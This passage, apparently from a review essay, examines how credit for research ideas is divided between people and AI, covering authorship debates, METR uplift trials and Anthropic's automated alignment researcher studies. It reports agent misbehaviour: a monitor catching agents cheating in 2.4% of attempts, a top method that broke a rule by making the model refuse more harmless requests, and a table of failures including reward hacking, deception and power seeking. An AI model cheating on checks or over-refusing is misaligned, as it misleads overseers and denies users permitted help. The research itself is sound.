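Pinter and Suchikova's interview includes an argument against making authors submit their prompts. There may be hundreds of prompts, they may contain unpublished or confidential data, and even the full set won't reproduce an answer without the same model version and settings. Reproducibility matters less for credit, because a log only has to record who first wrote the idea down. Confidentiality is the more serious objection, though authors could reduce the risk by publishing short excerpts or letting an editor inspect the log privately.

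Logs also miss everything that happens outside the exchange with the AI. According to the published statement for *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), the author learned in a conversation with a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, that an existing method also worked in the setting the paper studies. The author wondered whether a new algorithm could be based on it and asked GPT-6 Astra to try. A log of the exchange with Astra might make the approach look like the author's alone, and only the statement mentions Gawrychowski's part. The statement also describes a partial proof that the author had before using AI, which Astra then extended to the general case.

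Dated drafts and version histories can fill some of these gaps. If the tomato researcher's notes mentioned the soil a week before her first prompt, that would be good evidence the idea was hers. Neither kind of record shows whether a model took an idea from its training data. Still, a statement that assigns each main idea to someone is much easier to test against a log than a general claim that the authors used AI "for support".

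### The dispute over authorship

Most publishers do not allow AI systems to be authors. The ACM, the largest society in computer science, lets researchers create content with AI if they disclose it, but bars them from listing tools such as ChatGPT as authors. The usual reason is that authors must take responsibility for the work, which means answering questions about it, correcting its mistakes and accepting the consequences of misconduct. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI agents do not qualify as authors, however capable they are, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute.

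*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026), which describes a publishing system for joint work by people and AI, lists AI systems as co-authors because of their "substantive intellectual contributions". Kornai reviewed everything the AI systems wrote and is the only author who takes responsibility for the paper. Bianchini and Coroama do not list AI as an author but suspect that AI systems may become authors in the near future.

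The two sides disagree partly because Pennock treats authorship as a promise to stand behind the work, while Kornai treats it as recognition for contributing to it. Author lists have traditionally served both purposes, which caused few problems while everyone who had ideas could also answer for them. Refusing authorship to AI therefore doesn't settle who had the idea, and neither does the patent-law rule that only people can be inventors. Pennock also holds that human authors have a duty to disclose accurately what an AI agent contributed. The spanning-tree paper could fully meet that standard while stating that its main ideas did not come from its human authors.

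Making authorship depend on having the ideas would create a different problem, because some papers might have no author. Suchikova describes a clause in a draft Ukrainian law under which nobody could be the author of a work that a program generated automatically at their request. Such a rule might cover many of OpenAI's single-prompt manuscripts. Suchikova objects to the clause because somebody must remain accountable for what a paper claims.

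Responsibility becomes harder to interpret when the responsible person does not understand the work. Tian and Narayanan discuss a paper by Dimitris Papailiopoulos on how much information can pass through a channel that randomly loses bits. Papailiopoulos posed the question and steered a group of AI agents, which developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript. In a public account of the project, Papailiopoulos admitted not fully understanding the proof. People in large human teams also sign papers they only partly understand, but normally someone on the team can explain each part. An author in Papailiopoulos's position can promise to correct errors, but may be unable to answer a detailed question without asking the agents.

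Tian and Narayanan expect that, as AI produces more results, credit for discovery may matter less, while credit for formulating problems, checking results and explaining them matters more. Under that system, the spanning-tree paper would earn its authors recognition for the work they say they did, and someone who could not explain a proof would earn less, even as the sole author.

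## Can uplift studies tell better ideas from faster work?

Uplift is the change in what people achieve, or in the time they need, when they have AI help. A credit statement lists who did what in one project, but doesn't show how the project would have gone without AI. Researchers try to find that out by comparing similar work done with and without AI. Most of these comparisons measure time, so they can detect faster execution but often miss better ideas.

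### METR's trials with software developers

In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks people get help with, so the two groups of tasks should otherwise be similar. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

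The trial's measure was the change in completion time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted a cut of almost 40%. Instead, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after the trial, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

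Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, because it may write longer code and people may split one job into several. But listing tasks in advance also keeps most of conception out of the measurement. If the tomato researcher had entered "paste the leaves onto other backgrounds" as a task, the trial would have measured how much sooner she finished, but not the contribution of an AI system that had suggested the soil to her a week earlier. The measured time does include a little conception, since repairing a bug can require a new hypothesis about its cause, but the total doesn't show how much of the time went to thinking and how much to typing.

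METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code. Task time changed by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

METR considers these figures unreliable, and they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks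 that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. That fits METR's explanation, although the reanalysis also covers only tasks that developers were willing to submit.

Some developers also said agents had changed which tasks they attempted. For research, this may be one of the larger effects of AI, and a trial that fixes the tasks in advance can't measure it. METR is considering assigning everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back but would leave them no choice of problem. Another option is to have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The two groups could then choose different work, but METR expects more people to refuse to take part, and someone would have to compare the value of what each group did.

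### How much can faster execution speed up a project?

Suppose that a share p of a project's work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If execution takes eight weeks of a ten-week project and becomes ten times faster, those eight weeks shrink to 0.8. The project then takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even instant execution would leave the other two weeks, so the project could be at most five times faster.

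| Execution's share of the work | Execution twice as fast | Execution ten times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports experiencing it when its engineers were producing much more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code takes less effort to produce, they may do more coding and less of something else. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to allow for this when estimating what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer meant for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers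 are using more code per piece of research, or that much of the extra code has little value.

Kwa assumed that more code can partly make up for less of the other work. In the simplest version of the model, research output is multiplied by 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83. This estimate hardly changes with how easily code replaces other work, but it depends heavily on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function and helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

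A commenter on Kwa's post said that AI made it faster and cheaper to test product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

### Why better ideas need another measure

The reader's comment separates two quantities that together determine how much successful research a team produces:

successes per year = ideas tested per year × share of ideas that succeed

Faster execution raises the first quantity and better ideas raise the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs ten weeks to test an idea and one idea in ten works, so it has one success every 100 weeks on average. Making execution ten times faster, as in the example above, cuts that to 28 weeks. If AI instead doubles the share of ideas that work, the team has a success every 50 weeks, but a study of time per project would find no uplift because each project still takes ten weeks.

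The upper limit of five doesn't apply to better ideas. If every idea worked, this team would have ten times as many successes without doing anything faster. One success may also matter more than a dozen others. A better idea may take longer, too. Photographing more farms, for example, might help the tomato program more than pasting leaves, but a study of completion times would count the extra weeks as a loss.

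A time study can also overstate AI's contribution. If AI made projects 3.6 times faster but its ideas succeeded only a third as often, the team would have 1.2 times as many successes, but the study would still measure a 3.6-fold speed-up. This could happen in a laboratory that adopted a model's ideas because they looked good as proposals, as the AI ideas in the Stanford experiment did.

To measure the effect on ideas, researchers would have to randomise AI help before anyone has chosen a problem, then have people judge the results without knowing which group they came from. Such a trial would have to be very large, because most projects fail. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 projects in each group. If each project took the 103 hours that Si and colleagues' participants spent on average, the trial would need more than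 40,000 hours of work. The METR trial was feasible with 246 tasks because each took only about two hours and gave a usable measurement whether or not the idea behind it was good.

### The expenditure horizon

Another approach is to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to make quick gains at first and then slow down, so they make more progress than people only on budgets below the horizon.

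METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It first estimated how much work progress takes without AI. Two leading contributors said they had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together gave a 9.8% gain. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the record's code. The two estimates suggest about 16 hours of human work for each one-percent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure is uncertain, partly because it leaves out both the research behind published techniques that contributors borrowed and the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent thinking and chatting about ideas over the year.

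Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. One contributor described spending about 20 hours tinkering before the first sign that a particular record was possible, and 20 more on dead ends related to a different record. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick, and one late record took only ten minutes.

This makes the speed-up formula harder to interpret. In a time log for the speedrun, execution would probably account for most of the hours, since people were writing and testing code, but they spent many of those hours on ideas that did not work. An agent that coded faster would have shortened the failed attempts, while one that proposed the right idea on the first day would have prevented most of them. So a large share of time spent on execution does not mean that ideas matter little.

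METR then had six models start from record 78, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model use and computing. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a real gain of about 1.5% by the end of its run, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran their programs.

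These results combine conception and execution, since each agent had to find its own improvements and make them work. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the final gains much, which suggests the agents were short of good ideas. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged about 70% acceptable, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. One exception was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads the training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one".

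The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a one-percent gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5. The test also covered only agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much the same models would have helped the human contributors.

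### Studies that look at separate stages

Another way to find out where AI helps is to measure each stage of research separately. In *Dr. Claw*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a workspace of the same name, which they had built around existing coding agents. Seven AI researchers who had or were working towards doctorates compared the workspace with ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT and with working without AI. Judges who did not know which tools the researchers had used scored the output of each stage (ideation, experiments and publication) from 1 to 5.

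The researchers finished sooner with Dr. Claw at all three stages, and its output received the highest scores. The time savings were statistically significant for experiments and publication, with a corrected p-value of 0.047 against either alternative, but not for ideation, where it was 0.125. This difference is weak evidence that AI helps more with execution. With seven people and three comparisons, 0.047 is the lowest possible corrected p-value, and it requires all seven to differ in the same direction. A single researcher who saved no time on ideation would have made that result non-significant.

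The comparison also has more basic weaknesses. Song and colleagues recorded the work with Dr. Claw as it happened, but relied on the researchers' memories for the other two conditions. The researchers also had three weeks to practise with Dr. Claw, and the tasks differed between conditions. For ideation, the judges scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility, so a high score has the same limitation as any rating of an untested proposal. Song and colleagues call the statistics exploratory.

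*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) uses a much larger sample to study what happens when AI makes execution easier. Economists often thank their research assistants by name, and these assistants do much of the data cleaning, coding and literature searching that AI can now do. If AI simply replaced them, papers that used AI should thank fewer assistants. Fourie collected 56,585 working papers and, among the recent ones, compared papers that disclosed AI use with papers by the same economist that did not.

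Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.548 more assistants than other papers, a large difference given that the others averaged 0.83. They were also about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices. The difference in assistants came entirely from papers that used AI for operations such as coding or data analysis, which credited 0.679 more. Papers that disclosed AI only for writing did not credit more assistants.

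Fourie suggests that economists attempt wider studies, with more datasets and more checks, when execution takes less effort. If AI halves the hours of assistance needed for each analysis but the team runs three times as many analyses, total hours of assistance rise by half. A study of project time might then show no speed-up even though the team had accomplished much more. But wider studies aren't necessarily based on better ideas, and extra checks in an appendix probably reflect more execution on the same idea.

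The data can't establish that AI caused the difference. An economist may use AI mainly on ambitious projects that would have needed more assistants anyway, and a team that keeps careful records may be more likely to mention both AI and assistants. Most of the useful variation came from the equivalent of only three or four series of papers. Acknowledgements also don't show how many hours each person worked.

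### The AI companies' accounts of 2026

AI companies have better access to data on their own research than anyone else, and in 2026 they published some of it. The main accounts are Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their headline figures concern different kinds of contribution:

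| Source | Claim | Basis | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Lines of code | Execution |
| Anthropic | Research staff produce about 4 times as much with AI | Median estimate in a poll of 130 employees | Mostly execution |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview made a training program about 52 times faster | A fixed task with correctness checks | Execution, plus ideas for reaching a set goal |
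| Anthropic | Mythos chose a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases | 129 moments from real projects | Research judgement |
| OpenAI | Agents do 3.1 workdays for every human workday | Agents' running time | Unclear, since it measures effort |
| METR | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Mostly tasks with clear answers | All kinds together |

The poll asked employees about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out any benefit from AI leading them to better projects. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the figure is a strong claim if read literally, because the company would gain as much from AI as from having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. METR's programmers had wrongly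 believed that AI was saving them time, which is a good reason to distrust such estimates. In a May 2026 review, METR also judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

The 64% figure is the only one in the table that directly concerns research judgement. Anthropic chose moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 had won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, so the models were improving. On 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong move, though, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If nine in ten of a researcher's moves were strong, the model would have the better suggestion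 about a quarter of the time. It would still be useful as an adviser if the researcher could tell which of its suggestions were better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", in a passage that Kwa quotes. Anthropic also investigated early staff reports that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In a later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic still rated that model well below its human researchers and engineers.

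OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a claim about execution, since it defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision that redirects a project may take one sentence while the code that follows takes thousands of lines. The figures on human help are more informative. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and some of those interventions may have supplied an idea. In a November follow-up, OpenAI also reported where its researchers spend their time, which is an input to the speed-up formula.

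Unlike counts of code or agents' working hours, METR's estimate concerns how fast the models improve, so it would reflect better ideas as well as faster work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of a doubling ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

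In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the assessment to conclude that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold is a doubling of overall progress that AI plausibly caused, whichever part of the research AI improved. In a laboratory where execution is 80% of the work, progress would double if execution became 2.7 times faster and the ideas stayed the same, or if the work went no faster but twice as many ideas succeeded. The statement in the Mythos card supports the first explanation, at least for April 2026, but the overall rate of progress is consistent with both.

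## Do automated alignment researchers need ideas from people?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It includes training models not to deceive their users and working out how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

In two 2026 studies, researchers at Anthropic gave problems of this kind to automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are agents that propose alignment methods and test them. The agents did as well without specific ideas from people as with them. But they mostly adapted methods people had already published, and people had picked problems on which a program could score every attempt.

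### The weak-to-strong problem

If people have to train an AI system that knows more than they do, some of the answers they mark as correct will be wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) studies a small version of this problem with two language models. A weak model, the teacher, reads pairs of chat answers and marks which is better, often wrongly. The student, a model about eight times larger, has to learn to judge such pairs from the teacher's marks.

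The measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct marks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher picks the better answer 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25, while one that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

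### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total. They shared code and findings through a forum and could have their results scored as often as they liked. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

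These two scores are not a comparison of human ideas with AI ideas, because the researchers were testing how well existing methods worked, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also had less time, about 112 hours in total if they worked eight hours a day, which is about a seventh of what the agents had.

The agents did find methods that the researchers would probably not have tried, including some in directions the researchers had expected to fail. One of these methods, with a PGR of 0.75, throws away half of the training examples and keeps those whose labels fit the way the student already groups similar texts. In the tomato project, this would mean distrusting a "healthy" label on a photograph whose closest matches are all labelled "diseased". Understanding and checking the agents' methods took Wen and colleagues far less time than thinking of them would have.

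With unlimited scoring, a method could overfit to the quirks of one test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on the new tasks of judging mathematical solutions and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. This method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

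A test on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, was less successful, with an improvement of 0.5 points, small enough to be chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own account both describe the method tested as the agents' best. But the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the test does not show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

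It is also unclear whether the idea failed or people carried it out badly. The method estimates which of the teacher's marks are wrong, partly from the student's own choice between the two answers. The researchers made the student, Sonnet 4, choose "A" or "B" without any reasoning, and the resulting signal was too weak to correct the marks. They suspect that the fault was theirs and that a better way of asking might have worked.

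### Vague directions and specific ideas

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different hint to start with. One hint was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight. The hints were deliberately vague, and each agent had to come up with its own ideas.

Wen and colleagues also ran another nine agents without hints. This team progressed more slowly and reached almost three times the human baseline, or somewhat below 0.69. Its agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the agents with hints kept trying different things. But there was only one team of each kind, so luck could account for some of the difference.

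In informal trials during development, the agents did worse when given more detailed guidance. The researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to work from. Many of the ideas were alike, and others sounded sensible but did not work, which is consistent with the ideation-execution gap. Agents given only a vague direction could quickly test an idea and drop it if it failed. Because Claude wrote the specific ideas, the trials do not show how well specific ideas from people would have worked.

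Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. The results from agents without hints give this some support, since those agents still far outperformed the tuned methods from earlier papers. However, nine short hints from people seem to have helped much more than extra attempts in the same few directions.

### Ten alignment failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested specific ideas from people. Agents trained small open models to stop ten kinds of misbehaviour, and people selected three to five benchmarks for each kind. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

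The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method for doing poorly on any one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, while its ordinary average would be 57%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero.

Four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and posted the score to a shared forum. The rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities. The first version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the results:

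| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Share of the gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a loophole in its goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a text it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
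| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
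| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and none of the reported results came from the attempts with cheating.

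In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This was better than the April test on a production model, perhaps because the agent worked on the large model directly and nobody had to transfer a method from a small one. But the agent had been optimising for this audit, so the comparison with the released model probably overstates how well it did.

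### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They received $150 an hour and had up to eight hours for each idea. They could use AI to find papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented every idea as written, trained a model with it three times and scored the results.

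The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the failures the human ideas were weak, since none both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives deception as an example of the result. The agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over their best methods from several runs, and the researchers closed 20%, averaged over all the proposals from six people. According to the same summary, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so one researcher must have closed well over half of the gap at the first attempt.

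It was also the only attempt. The agents saw a score after every try and could revise their methods, while the researchers never saw a score. The best human proposal on deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. Like the Stanford experiment, this study tested first versions of people's ideas, but it compared them with AI ideas that had been revised many times.

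The number of attempts also favours the agents. For each failure there were about four human ideas and 150 AI methods. If all had been equally promising, the best would still have come from the agents about 97% of the time, because they supplied 150 of the 154. Some of this advantage is real, since a laboratory that needs a working method benefits from 150 attempts. Running five agents for 6.4 hours also cost only about $130 in model use, excluding GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

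The rest of the advantage is luck, since the highest of 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also audited four of the agents' deception methods in simulated conversations, and the winning method was no safer than one from the middle of the ranking. The comparison with people used the benchmarks that the agents had been trying to improve their scores on, and the gap might have been smaller on tests that neither side had optimised for.

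Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They do not treat it as a direct contest between people and agents. A fairer contest would give the human researchers the same benchmark scores as the agents and time to act on them. It might also need to use researchers from leading AI companies, who may have stronger ideas and more resources to develop them.

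### How original were the agents' methods?

The agents relied heavily on published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach with a clear precedent in a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Most of these methods would count as adapted or imported on METR's provenance scale.

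The human ideas were not obviously more original than the AI ones. The best human and AI methods for deception share the same central idea, which is to train the model to answer a question under pressure as it would answer the same question asked plainly. Both build on earlier papers that did something similar. The researcher's version focused on questions where the model gave in to pressure. The agent's version added pairs of texts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. Without these pairs, the model might have learned to contradict whatever it read.

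In this case the person and the agent had almost the same conception, and the difference in their scores came from detailed design, revision and perhaps chance. That fits Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, in which nearly all the models found the same winning ideas but differed in how well they tested them.

Chen and colleagues also had language models rate the novelty of the methods from 1 to 100. The agents' winning methods scored 39 on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. In two further runs, the agents could train a model only after a judge rated their idea surprising enough. The novelty of the winning methods rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark scores were at least as good. In the simulated conversations, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents can move away from familiar techniques when the rules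 require it, but two runs and a panel of AI judges are weak evidence that the ideas were truly new.

Another experiment shows that the choice of technique mattered more than the number of attempts. In one sycophancy run, the agents could use only ordinary training on example answers, though they could create any examples they liked. They proposed more methods than in any other version of the experiment but closed only 4.5% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues also allowed a technique that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of itself, the agents closed 18.7%. With no restriction, they closed 26.4%. More attempts therefore help only if the agents can find the right kind of idea, and here they could find it in the literature.

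The literature survey may have been an important human contribution, since it described methods people had invented. Among agents without internet access, those with a survey closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap and those without one closed 20.7%. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than 8.7 percentage points.

### Human ideas as starting points

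Chen and colleagues tested whether starting from a person's idea would help the agents. They began 30 new runs with one human proposal each, and instructed the agents to implement the proposal faithfully, then improve it, and to switch to another approach only if that clearly worked better after a fair trial. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

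By the earlier calculation, the conception shortfall was close to zero, because supplying an idea did not raise the score. That can happen either because the agent already has good ideas or because the supplied idea is mediocre. The human ideas here had never been tested, and several scored zero when Chen and colleagues tried them as written. The result shows that a typical eight-hour idea from an experienced researcher added little. A proven idea might add much more, as the expert designs did for GPU kernels.

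The runs without a human proposal also drew on human ideas, because the agents in both groups read the same survey of published work. The experiment tests whether agents that can already read what other people have discovered need a person to choose their starting point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether human ideas help.

### Why did directions help in only one of the studies?

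In the April study, agents received hints about where to look and had to come up with their own ideas, while in the August study they received complete methods and had to spend their early attempts on them. An agent with a poor proposal therefore lost time, whereas one with a vague hint could abandon its first idea within an hour. Specific ideas also did worse than vague directions in the informal trials in April.

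The April hints also gave each of the nine agents a different starting point. In the 30 August runs, all the agents on a team received the same proposal, which could not stop them from converging. Chen and colleagues tested whether sharing a proposal was the problem by running three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. The first kind had no human idea, the second shared one idea, and in the third each of the five agents received a different idea.

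The teams with five ideas started with a wider range of methods. Chen and colleagues measured the range in bits, from 0 if every recent method belongs to the same family to 3 if all eight families are equally common. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. All three kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits, which is about the value when 92% of the methods belong to one family and the rest to another. Their scores were too close to rank reliably, although the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

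Convergence probably hurt the agents' results less in August because the familiar techniques worked. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not get better scores. In April, the best published method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that stayed close to familiar approaches was likely to miss something better. If this explanation is right, human directions are most useful on problems that published methods don't yet solve well.

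The August evidence is also stronger, because it comes from 30 runs of each kind, while the April comparison had one team of each kind. The August agents also used a newer model, which may have needed less help. The August study tested only complete proposals, so giving vague hints to some of its teams would separate these explanations.

### What people had already decided

People made several important decisions before any agent started work. In April they chose a problem that Anthropic calls unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measures success. In August they chose the ten failures, checked samples from every candidate benchmark by hand, and picked models that still had room to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes this as an early stage of automation, in which people set the targets and agents work towards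 them, though agents still make many small judgements even on well-defined tasks.

The choice of benchmarks largely determined whether the agents found anything useful. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. The agents found a method that worked more widely only when people supplied several different tests.

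People also had to anticipate which improvements they would not want. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of misbehaviour together. They rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests, a rule people had written before the run began. The agents' highest-scoring method, at 48.0, broke this rule and would have counted as their best result without it. The best method that obeyed the rule scored 21.6.

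Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents propose and test more of the ideas. The work requires research judgement, and neither study measured whether agents could do it, because the agents received their problems and measures ready-made.

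## Which contributions to alignment research are hardest to check?

In both AAR studies, a program scored every attempt, so a bad idea or faulty code usually showed up as a low score. Much alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could then produce convincing but badly wrong research, even without trying to deceive anyone. They worry mostly about errors of research judgement, such as misreading what a set of results shows about safety.

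### The undetected-errors argument

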